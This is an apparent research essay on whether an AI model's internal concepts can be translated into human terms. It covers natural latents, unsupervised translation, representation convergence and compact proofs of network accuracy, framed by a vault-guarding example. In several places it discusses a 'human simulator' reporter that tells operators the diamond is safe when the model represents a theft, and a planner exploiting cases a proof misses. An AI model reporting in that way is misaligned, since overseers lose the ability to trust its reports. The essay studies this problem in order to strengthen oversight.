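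In a puzzle for one concept, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more aggressive square, which tempted Black to push a pawn in front of the king, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White with the better position because the pawn has been pushed; otherwise White would be lost. The player who studied this concept improved from none of four puzzles correct to two.

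The researchers could describe the general idea but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. If the improvement is real, the player learned from the examples something that nobody can yet define. The player didn't need a new word to start using it, though one might help players discuss it.

Other learners may need more help than world champions do. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who studied electrical circuits on their own, with explanations generated by a language model, or with short explanations written by experts. It then tested them on two related subjects. The generated explanations weren't yet good enough to teach people the intended strategy, and automatic ratings of their quality were poor predictors of how much people learned.

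### Could a whole world-model be untranslatable?

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a conceptual scheme wholly different from ours makes no sense. If he was right, a very advanced model couldn't divide the world so differently that none of its concepts correspond to anything people can think. To say that some beings have a wholly different scheme, we have to suppose that what they say is largely true but that we can't translate it. But Davidson held that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. For example, Tarski required that "snow is white" be true if and only if snow is white, and we have to understand the sentence on the right-hand side. We could never fill in that side for an untranslatable language, so we would have no grounds for calling its sentences true, or for calling them sentences at all.

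He didn't think that partial failures of translation revealed a different scheme either. Suppose a ketch (a kind of two-masted boat) sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" for ketches. We can interpret him only by assuming that he is right about most things, and then we can't sharply separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. As with Quine's rabbits, more than one way of dividing the difference between concepts and beliefs may fit what he says.

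Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that partial failures of translation were real and common. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he discussed eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Most of their words have modern equivalents, but a small group of terms that people had to learn together does not. "Dephlogisticated air" sometimes meant oxygen and sometimes air with extra oxygen, so no single modern phrase can replace it everywhere. But Kuhn also argued that a historian can learn the old terms, much as a child learns a first language, and teach them to readers. Davidson had already remarked that Kuhn was good at describing older ways of thinking in modern words.

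Kuhn's picture is more useful to a translator because it predicts small groups of terms that people must learn together. Davidson's argument does provide some reassurance against a complete mismatch. It applies only by analogy, since a network doesn't speak a language, but we credit a network with a world-model for similar reasons, because it succeeds at tasks we can describe, such as predicting footage or winning at chess. If nothing in the network corresponded to anything we could describe, we would lose those reasons. Evidence from chess supports the same conclusion. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. Neither the argument nor the evidence establishes how large the shared part must be, though some latent variables are provably common to any two good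 models under certain conditions.

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with a thought experiment about people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could talk to each other and know many things, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If one of them argued that concepts beyond their grasp made no sense, he would be wrong. We might be in the same position relative to some other mind. We could still share many concepts with that mind, just as a nine-year-old and a physicist agree about most tables and chairs.

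### Which gaps are permanent

People can learn a concept that they merely lack a word for, but someone first has to find it, define it or collect good examples of it, and teach it. If a model has thousands of such concepts, people may never learn most of them, even though they could learn any particular one.

Sometimes the model lacks a concept that people have. Suppose someone asks the SmartVault's reporter who legally owns the diamond. Ownership doesn't affect the footage, so the predictor may not represent it. If so, a faithful reporter should report that. The answer would have to come from another source, such as a lawyer, but this isn't a failure of translation, because the world-model contains nothing about ownership to translate.

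A question can also rely on a distinction that the model doesn't make. Every square in the four-square corridor is in the left or right half, but the middle square of the five-square corridor is in neither. When the agent is there, a translator can say exactly where it is and still have no correct answer to "Left half or right half?" No further facts about the network would help. If the question matters because someone told the agent to stay in the left half, that person has to decide whether they want the middle square to count. This is another case of de Blanc's ontological crisis.

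A concept can also be too complex for a person to hold. Suppose a concept depends on 30 yes-or-no features. These can occur in 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations, and the concept either applies or doesn't apply to each. There are 2 to the power 2³⁰ such concepts. Fewer than one in a thousand of them has a description that is even ten bits shorter than the full list of a billion yes-or-no answers, because there are too few shorter descriptions for the rest. That list takes up as much space as the text of about 200 novels. A new word would let us refer to the concept, but we would still have to learn the list before we could apply it.

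A network with a billion weights has room for such a list, but training may never produce one, because the network would have to memorise the answers case by case. Concepts that help with prediction usually have some regularity, which makes a shorter description possible. Nobody knows how many of these descriptions are still too long for people to grasp. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) gives a possible example in AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes far better than people can but whose discoveries have not so far given scientists new intuitions.

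Writing, software and teamwork extend the limit of what people can handle, but as long as there is a limit, some possible concepts will always lie beyond it and can't be fully translated. The translator can still name such a concept, indicate whether it applies in a particular case, and report any consequence that people have a concept for. If the predictor represents a plan as losing the diamond because of ten thousand interacting details, the operators can learn that the diamond will be gone, but they can't follow the reason well enough to check it themselves.

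## When translation between two world-models is guaranteed

In Nagel's thought experiment, nine-year-olds and physicists share the concept of a table, but the children cannot understand general relativity. If people stand in a similar relation to an AI model, it would help to know which concepts the two must share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's model must contain another agent's concept. They also prove that, in their setting, no weaker conditions guarantee this.

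### Two agents who make the same predictions

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same environment. They agree on how to pick out two parts of what they observe, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and they give the same probability to every combination of their values. But they may explain these observations with completely different latent variables, which are variables they don't observe directly.

A latent mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if the two are independent once we know its value. For example, suppose we roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, and call the first 500 rolls *X*₁ and the rest *X*₂. If we see many sixes in the first half, we expect many in the second. But if we already knew the bias, the first half wouldn't change what we expect from the second, so the bias mediates between them.

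A latent is redundant if we can work it out from either part alone. For example, if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are small patches from a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant insofar as we can identify it from either patch.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container is an example. We can estimate it precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are approximately independent. The die's bias is also approximately a natural latent, because 500 rolls are enough to estimate it well. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls this way because their error bounds become poor when each roll is treated as a separate observable.

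Their first theorem is that if a latent *M* mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a latent *R* is redundant, then *M* determines *R*. Once we fix a value of *M*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent. Because *R* is redundant, we can compute it from either *X*₁ or *X*₂. If *R* could still be either red or blue, independence means we would sometimes get red from *X*₁ and blue from *X*₂, but the two results always agree. So each value of *M* leaves only one possible value of *R*.

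Suppose Alice's latent is a mediator. The second theorem shows that Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine hers, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

If her latent is natural, it is redundant, and the first theorem applies because Bob's latent mediates. For the other direction, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. It counts as a mediator because once we know *X*₁, it can no longer vary with *X*₂. Alice's guarantee therefore requires *X*₁ to determine her latent. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ must determine her latent as well, which makes it redundant.

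We have to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise, she could choose a latent with only one possible value, which any latent of Bob's would trivially determine.

If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other. The two latents can then differ only in how they label the same values, which removes much of the ambiguity that arises when many translations fit the same evidence. The guarantee covers only these latents. Bob may have other latents that Alice's don't determine, and these may have no counterpart in her model.

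### Two cameras and a fake diamond

In the SmartVault example, Alice stands for the operators and Bob for the predictor. Two cameras watch the pedestal, and we assume the predictor's variables account for everything their pictures have in common. If people could always tell from either picture alone whether the diamond was there, the predictor's variables would determine the answer, and a direct translator for this question would exist.

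But if a thief can leave a fake that fools both cameras, the operators can't tell from either picture whether the diamond is there. The redundant concept is then "the cameras show a diamond", and the theorem guarantees a translation only for that concept. The operators could choose observables that would expose a fake, such as the stone's density and how well it conducts heat. The theorem would then require the predictor to share their expectations about these properties, although it was trained only on footage. In the published discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader raised the general problem that people often care about things they can't determine from their usual sensors.

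In the same discussion, the authors' side warns that anyone who applies the work directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused". Even so, based on the theorem, developers could look for pairs of observables that both reveal what people care about.

### Measuring what a translation loses

Real observables rarely determine a concept exactly, so the theorems would be of little use if small errors ruined them. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors with entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty. If a variable's possible values have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

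$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it always lands heads, the entropy is zero. *H*(*R* | *M*) is the entropy that *R* still has, on average, after we learn *M*. It is zero exactly when *M* determines *R*, so it measures how much information a translation from *M* to *R* loses.

For two observables, the approximate form of the first theorem is

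$$H(R\mid M)\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Here ε_med is the information, in bits, that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still carry about each other once we know *M*. The redundancy error ε_red is the most entropy that *R* can have left after we learn either *X*₁ or *X*₂.

In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, Carol considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is the mediator *M*, and ε_med is zero because the flips are independent once we know the bias. *R* is the first batch's median. We can determine it exactly from the first batch but can only guess it from the second.

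The guess is nearly always right. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. This range covers 6% of the possible biases, and the median has about 1 bit of entropy within it, so the average entropy should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

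We can halve this bound by counting the two redundancy errors separately, because the error for the first batch is zero. The actual loss is even smaller, about 0.04 bits. Someone who knew the bias and guessed the more likely side would predict the median correctly about 99% of the time.

The median is therefore easy to translate, but it explains little. It is nearly always heads whether a coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time, so someone who knows only the median can still learn from the first batch how many heads to expect in the second. The coin's bias explains this connection, but neither batch determines the bias exactly, so neither the median nor the exact bias meets both conditions perfectly.

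### How noise destroys exact natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of *X*₁ always equals some function of *X*₂, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once we know that shared value. For example, if two thermometers always agree on the whole number of degrees and their decimal places are unrelated noise, the whole number is an exact natural latent.

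A little noise in the shared part is enough to destroy the guarantee. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, an essay from June 2026, considers two sensors that each read 0 or 1. The first reading is a fair coin toss. The second usually copies the first, but sometimes it is a fresh coin toss instead.

| How often a fresh toss replaces the copy | Information both sides can extract with certainty | Information each reading carries about the other |
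|---|---|---|
| never | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% of the time | 0 bits | 0.955 bits |
| 10% of the time | 0 bits | 0.714 bits |

With any noise, every pair of readings is possible. Suppose Alice computes something from the first sensor and Bob computes something from the second, and their results must always agree. Alice's result when her sensor reads 0 must match Bob's result whether his reads 0 or 1, because both pairs can occur. The same is true when her sensor reads 1. All four results are therefore the same, so they contain no information about the readings.

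However, a mediator, which fully explains the connection between the readings, must carry more information than they share. If the second sensor shows the opposite of the first 10% of the time, the readings share 0.531 bits, but a mediator must carry at least 0.873 bits about them. The essay concludes that an exact natural latent exists only when the most information that both sides can extract with certainty equals the least that a mediator must carry. These two quantities, both from 1970s information theory, are almost never equal.

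How close can a latent come to satisfying both conditions? *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, from July 2026, answers this for pairs of measurements that follow bell curves. It uses a more lenient redundancy error than Wentworth and Lorell do, counting only what the second measurement would add to our knowledge of the latent once we have the first. If the measurements have correlation ρ, and the latent must explain all of it, the average of the two redundancy errors is at least

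$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)\ \text{bits}.$$

This approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. The same half bit appears with the biased die. When Alice has a long run of rolls, an equally long run from Bob doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. Halving the variance gives her half a bit of information, however many rolls she already had.

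If a latent is allowed to leave some of the correlation unexplained, the errors can be smaller. For nearly identical measurements, the best compromise has an error of about a fifth of a bit on each condition. That is small when the measurements share a lot of information, such as the roughly six bits they share at a correlation of 0.9999. Concepts that are only approximately natural can therefore still be worth translating, though part of their content will be lost.

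If a latent is approximately natural by the lenient standard, it remains open whether there must be another that is approximately natural by the strict one. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this kind, then withdrew it because it had a fatal flaw.

### When one agent predicts better

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. People and an advanced model won't always agree, especially where the model has learned something that people don't know. For example, a model that has learned why a harmless-looking memory access corrupts the camera will predict different footage from a person who doesn't know this.

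Wentworth and Lorell had already found that near agreement isn't enough to guarantee translation, at least by one common measure. Their example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either one's mind.

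Their predictions differ by only 50 bits. Yet the million copied bits are very nearly a natural latent for Alice, while Bob's natural latent is empty because the input and output share no information in his model. His latent therefore contains nothing that helps translate hers.

Readers objected that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree in any ordinary sense, since a single use of the channel would show which was right. This is a fair criticism of the measure. People and models with similar experience may never differ in this way, but nobody has proved it. Wentworth and Lorell proved some stability for a particular latent, though they call the bound mediocre because it worsens as the number of observables grows. They also mention a version of the theory, based on the lengths of computer programs, that avoids the problem. A good result for near agreement would matter a great deal, because it would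 cover any subject on which a model predicted only slightly better than people.

Even with perfect agreement, the theorems show only that a map from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. Suppose Alice's latent is a pair of large prime numbers and Bob's is their product. His latent determines hers, because a product of two primes has only one factorisation, but nobody knows a fast way to find those factors on an ordinary computer. Alice would also need to know which part of Bob's model contains the product. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still work out which words refer to which natural latents.

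### Translating without parallel texts

Human translators usually learn from examples in both languages. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) proves that a nearly correct translator can sometimes be found from untranslated texts alone. The work came from researchers at Project CETI, which studies the calls of sperm whales.

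They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences and four English ones. The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals). "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, which matches "sharks". The other word that appears with "siarc" is "eog", so it should mean "salmon", and "bennog" is then "herring".

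In the general theory, the correct translator is the one that a being fluent in both languages would use. We don't have that translator, but we have a set of candidates and a prior, which scores how plausible a text is in the target language. A language model could provide these scores. We run each candidate on all the source texts and keep the one whose translations are most plausible overall.

A wrong translation may seem plausible until it is read in context. In one of their examples, the correct translation describes returning from a reef and seeing sea turtles there. If a translator changes "reef" to "ocean basin" in the first paragraph only, GPT-3 assigns the text a probability about 10,000 times lower. If the translator changes the word throughout, the probability is still about 1,000 times lower than for the correct translation, presumably because turtles don't live at the bottom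 of the ocean.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove error bounds for two simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states that one thing stands in some relation to another, as in the Welsh example. The source language has *r* things and the target language has *n*. Each thing in the target language has *d* relations on average, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two languages agree about which relations hold. With *m* source sentences, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is, with 99% probability, at most a constant times

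$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d}+\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{m}}.$$

More text shrinks the second term but not the first. Suppose a language describes only three animals, each of which eats the next in a circle. If we rotate the names, every sentence remains true, so no amount of text would show which animal is which. A richer set of relations makes such coincidences less likely, so complex languages are easier to translate in this theory.

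The other kind of language has no particular structure. The two languages share only some nonsense, meaning texts such as "I died 3 times tomorrow" that neither would contain. If a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense, the source language draws on |*T*| texts, and there are *N* candidate translators, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

$$\frac6\alpha\,\max\!\left(\frac1m,\frac{16}{|T|}\right)\ln\frac{6N}{\delta}.$$

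Suppose a tenth of texts are nonsense and each candidate translator takes a million bits to describe. About 4 billion sample texts are then enough to get the error below 1% with 99% confidence, provided the source language has at least 67 billion possible texts. Longer descriptions require proportionally more samples. For some sets of candidate translators, no method can reduce the number of samples needed by more than a constant factor.

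Both results assume that the correct translator is among the candidates, that it never gives two source texts the same translation, and that the prior gives every correct translation a nonzero probability. Where English has no word for what a whale means, the correct translation might be only "something about echolocation", which loses detail. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the framework to such losses, but the bounds above don't cover them. The bounds also don't limit the computation needed to find the best candidate.

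This method needs no labelled answers, so we could apply it to a network without relying on a fallible teacher. We would treat the network's internal states as the source language and look for the most plausible translation into English. But the prior can introduce the same bias as a fallible teacher. On most nights, "The diamond is safe" is more plausible than an account of an elaborate theft. A prior based on human writing might therefore favour a human simulator over a direct translator, unless enough of the other translations make sense only if the theft took place.

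It would also be hard to tell whether the method had worked. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who communicate through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

### Do trained networks converge?

There are reasons to expect different networks to learn similar concepts even when nobody designs them to. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system with limited capacity might use it to predict one thing from another. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that must still work after losing any one input might keep track of it. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two further explanations: training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one.

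In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main test compares a vision model with a language model. Suppose we give the vision model 1,001 photographs and the language model their captions. For each photograph, we find the ten others that produce the most similar activity in the vision model. We do the same for its caption in the language model and count how many of the ten match. If the models were unrelated, 1% would match on average. Huh and colleagues found that the share of matches increased as models became more capable.

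Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of this trend comes from the measurements. Larger networks use more numbers to represent each input, which raises scores on some similarity measures even when two networks have nothing in common. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, so the best score can be misleadingly high by chance.

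To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and repeated the full procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity that exceeded what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Image and text networks still showed significant similarity in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

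Later work disputes how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds it in relations that span the whole set of inputs as well as among near neighbours. But this wider convergence also weakens as the test demands closer agreement about distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding that agreement between vision and language models falls sharply as the test set grows if the number of neighbours compared stays fixed, but remains stable if that number grows in proportion. We would expect this if the models agreed about which pictures are broadly alike but not about the closest matches.

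Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the original trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. They also found that separately trained vision and language models can agree more than models deliberately trained to match images with text. Yet two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still agree substantially more than a vision model and a language model do.

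*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including comparisons with the human brain, overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity between networks doesn't establish what their representations are about. Two networks could agree perfectly about the test photographs even if one tracked diamonds and the other tracked only their appearance.

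These experiments don't test for natural latents, and agreement about neighbours is a far weaker condition than one network's latent determining another's. Most of them also compare how networks represent fixed images and texts. A translator for the SmartVault needs concepts that still apply when the system acts, for example when it moves the diamond or interferes with a camera. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) begins to study convergence in models that predict the results of actions and describes the question as largely unexplored.

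## Turning an explanation of a network into a proved claim

Showing that two networks resemble each other doesn't prove what either will do. Running a network on every possible input would prove what it does, but usually takes far too long. Because the problem is hard in the worst case, there is probably no shortcut that works for every network. But a particular trained network may follow a regular procedure, and someone who understands it might prove a claim about all inputs without trying each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) was the first to demonstrate this.

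### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network is a one-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights. They wanted to prove claims such as "this network is right on at least 95% of all sequences". There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a percentage, and the argument shows that this percentage never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The record of this calculation is the longest part of the proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof.

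A program that always returns 0% gives a valid proof of a claim with no useful information. At the other extreme, the program can run the network on every sequence and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which no valid proof can exceed, and the average was 99.92%. But it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network, and adding a fifth number to the sequences would multiply the operation count by at least 64.

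### How an explanation shortens the proof

The network scores each number in the sequence and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each number contributes to the output in proportion to its weight. Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the number's size, and that raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 5, 12, 40, 17, 40 therefore gets over a trillion times the weight of 17. The rest of the network mostly copies whichever number has the most weight, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

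The proof can use this explanation to reduce the number of sequences that need checking. Because the network averages the contributions, its behaviour on a mixture of numbers lies between its behaviour on simpler sequences. If it is right on 5, 5, 40, 17 and on 12, 12, 40, 17, along with a few similar sequences, it must also be right on 5, 12, 40, 17. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (which the network treats specially) and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few variants. The program also assumes the least favourable order instead of checking every order.

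Numbers far below the largest get very little weight, so the program can also treat them as a group and assume the most harmful one is present. It then doesn't have to check every possible third number.

This saves time but makes the worst-case estimate more pessimistic, much as checking each ReLU unit separately overestimated the output of Bollig's three-unit network. If two parts of a network both depend on the largest number, a program that takes each part's worst case separately can treat that number as high in one part and low in the other. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this added pessimism by accounting for the shared dependence in one place.

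| What the program does | Operations, roughly | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without accounting for shared dependence | 2 million | 34.9% |

They tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 networks and tested the approach on 604 more networks with other sequence lengths. Shorter proofs generally established lower figures. Among proofs of similar length, the figure tended to be higher when the explanation fitted the network more closely.

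The exhaustive check shows that nearly all of the network's answers are right, but the shorter proof establishes only that at least 70% are. Almost all of the remaining 30% are right answers that the shorter proof can't show to be right.

### Structureless error

Much of this residue comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. An explanation leaves out small parts of the network that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for their worst possible combination. Suppose it leaves out 100 terms, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, the size of their sum will usually be about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network is almost certainly right, but the proof fails.

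Multiplication makes the problem worse. The network's scores come from multiplying four tables of weights, called matrices. Once we remove the main pattern, in which the score rises by about 7 for each step up in number, each matrix leaves a remainder that looks like noise. The question is how far these remainders, multiplied together, could favour one number over another. Gross and colleagues calculated this in several ways for one network:

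| How they bounded the effect of the remainders | Largest possible effect on the score | Equivalent steps in number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them and inspect the result | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them, then use the most the product can stretch any list of numbers | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Find the most each one can stretch a list, then multiply the four figures | 43 | 6 |
| The same, with a cheaper overestimate for each one | 2,732 | 390 |

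The actual effect is too small to make the network output a number just below the largest instead of the largest. But a proof based on the last row would have to allow for an effect big enough to make it output a number 390 steps lower, when there are only 64 numbers. Each matrix stretches some lists more than others, and the calculation that takes less compute has to assume that whatever one matrix stretches most, the next matrix also stretches most. Multiplying the matrices shows that this doesn't happen, but nobody has a short explanation of why.

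Another method, whose computation also grows only in proportion to the number of weights, gave a much better bound of 97, or about 14 steps. A proof that uses it can succeed only when the largest number exceeds every smaller number in the sequence by roughly 14 or more, which is true of about 40% of sequences. Proofs of this kind established an average accuracy of 31.6%. Most of the gap between that and 99.9% arises because the proofs allow for errors that the networks don't make.

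### Adding remainders and combining rearrangements

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU units, which most networks rely on. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with 512 of them. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had explained most parts of such networks, but they could confirm what the ReLU layer did only by trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

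The network represents numbers as angles on a circle. Yip and colleagues found that its ReLU units approximate an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the integral is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Here *k* is one of several frequencies that the network has learned and uses. The right-hand side is greatest when *c* is the correct remainder, so that answer gets the highest score. Each unit supplies one rectangle, at its own angle φ. The formula contains both φ and 2φ, and the angle in each unit's output weights was indeed almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights.

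This explanation lets us bound the error with school calculus. For one frequency, the rectangles are about 0.054 wide on average, and the curve's slope never exceeds 2. If the rectangles were evenly spaced, the total error would be at most 0.17, while the value for the right answer is 0.67. The real rectangles are less regular, so the bound is looser. Yip and colleagues obtained useful bounds in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the layer on every pair. These bounds apply to the error of one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network.

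*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves accuracy for whole networks with ReLU units. The networks take two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

Their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that the right answer has the same lead for every pair, so one run is enough to find that lead. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. For example, if the right answer leads by 8 in the ideal network and the differences can reduce that by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

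The program ran about three times as fast as checking every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 trained networks, but returned 0% for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks that failed departed from the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked some of the units it required. The average proved accuracy was 91.7% among the 55 networks where the researchers found no such departure.

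A wrong explanation can lower the figure this program proves but can't make it false, because the program measures the distance between the ideal and the real network. This makes proof a stricter test than some experiments. Researchers had supported an earlier explanation of the same networks by changing parts of a network and observing the effects. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network where that explanation couldn't be true. When they turned the explanation into a proof, the proved figure was 0% for every network. They acknowledge that a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may have failed only through needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The earlier explanation had also identified some real structure.

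### Towards language models

People had to design each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could in principle work for any network with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity across many layers as a single list of features.

The procedure compares the real activity in each layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. If the two differ by at most ε before a layer, then after it they differ by at most

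$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=K\varepsilon+\tau,$$

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and τ is the error that the reconstruction adds at that layer. Suppose *K* is 2 and τ is 0.01 in every layer. After ten layers the bound is about 10, or a thousand times the error added by one layer, even if the real error stays tiny. This is structureless error again, and it gets worse with depth.

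The main experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories. The bounds were useful within a single layer containing ReLU-like units, but vacuous for the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same unit at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for on average 30% of the total effect on a unit. A training penalty raised this to 80%, which should make a short proof easier, while increasing the reconstruction error by only 20%. But when the researchers replaced the middle layer's activity with the penalized crosscoder's reconstruction, the model kept only about half as much of its performance as it did with the ordinary crosscoder's reconstruction.

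Complete and useful proofs of accuracy therefore cover one-layer networks on small mathematical tasks. In a language model of even modest size, they cover only one layer at a time.

### What a proof of accuracy is about

A short program can find the largest of four numbers, so the right answer has an exact definition. Nobody has such a definition for "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" The SmartVault's developers could write a simulator of the vault and prove that a translator is right in at least 95% of simulated cases. The proof would be valid, but it would not cover a real thief who used a trick missing from the simulator.

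Even within the simulator, 95% is an average. If thefts make up 3% of the cases, a translator that always outputs "the diamond is safe" is 97% accurate. Developers could prove a separate accuracy figure for thefts, but the planner might still find the cases that the proof didn't cover.

Proving that a translator is accurate doesn't prove that it is faithful, since a human simulator could be right in every case the proof covers. A proof of faithfulness would need an agreed standard for what each internal state represents.

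### Statistical guarantees for explanations

If we wanted only the average accuracy of Gross and colleagues' networks, random testing would give a better figure than their compact proofs. With 10,000 random sequences, we could be 95% confident that a network's true accuracy was no more than 1.2 percentage points below the measured one, without knowing how the network worked. But there would be a 5% chance that the claim was false.

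Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same kind of statistics to explanations. Researchers often label a unit in an image network by running the network on sample images and choosing, from a list of concepts, the one whose presence best matches the unit's activity. The match might be a coincidence of the sample. One way to measure it is by accuracy, the share of images in which the unit is on when the concept is present and off when it is absent. With *n* random images and a list of |*C*| concepts, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every measured accuracy is within

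$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. For 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, this margin is 2.3 percentage points. The chosen concept's true accuracy is then at most 4.6 points below that of the best concept on the list. Even a list of a million concepts raises the margin only to 3 points.

A unit can match a concept with high accuracy and still be a poor sign that the concept is present. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a concept is present in one image in 1,000 and a unit is on for 5% of images. The accuracy is 95% because the concept is usually absent and the unit is usually off, but fewer than 2% of the images that turn the unit on contain the concept. Another measure is the chance that the unit is more active for an image with the concept than for one without it. This measure avoids the problem but requires far more data for rare concepts.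 With the same 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, its margin of error for a concept this rare is 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too wide to be useful.

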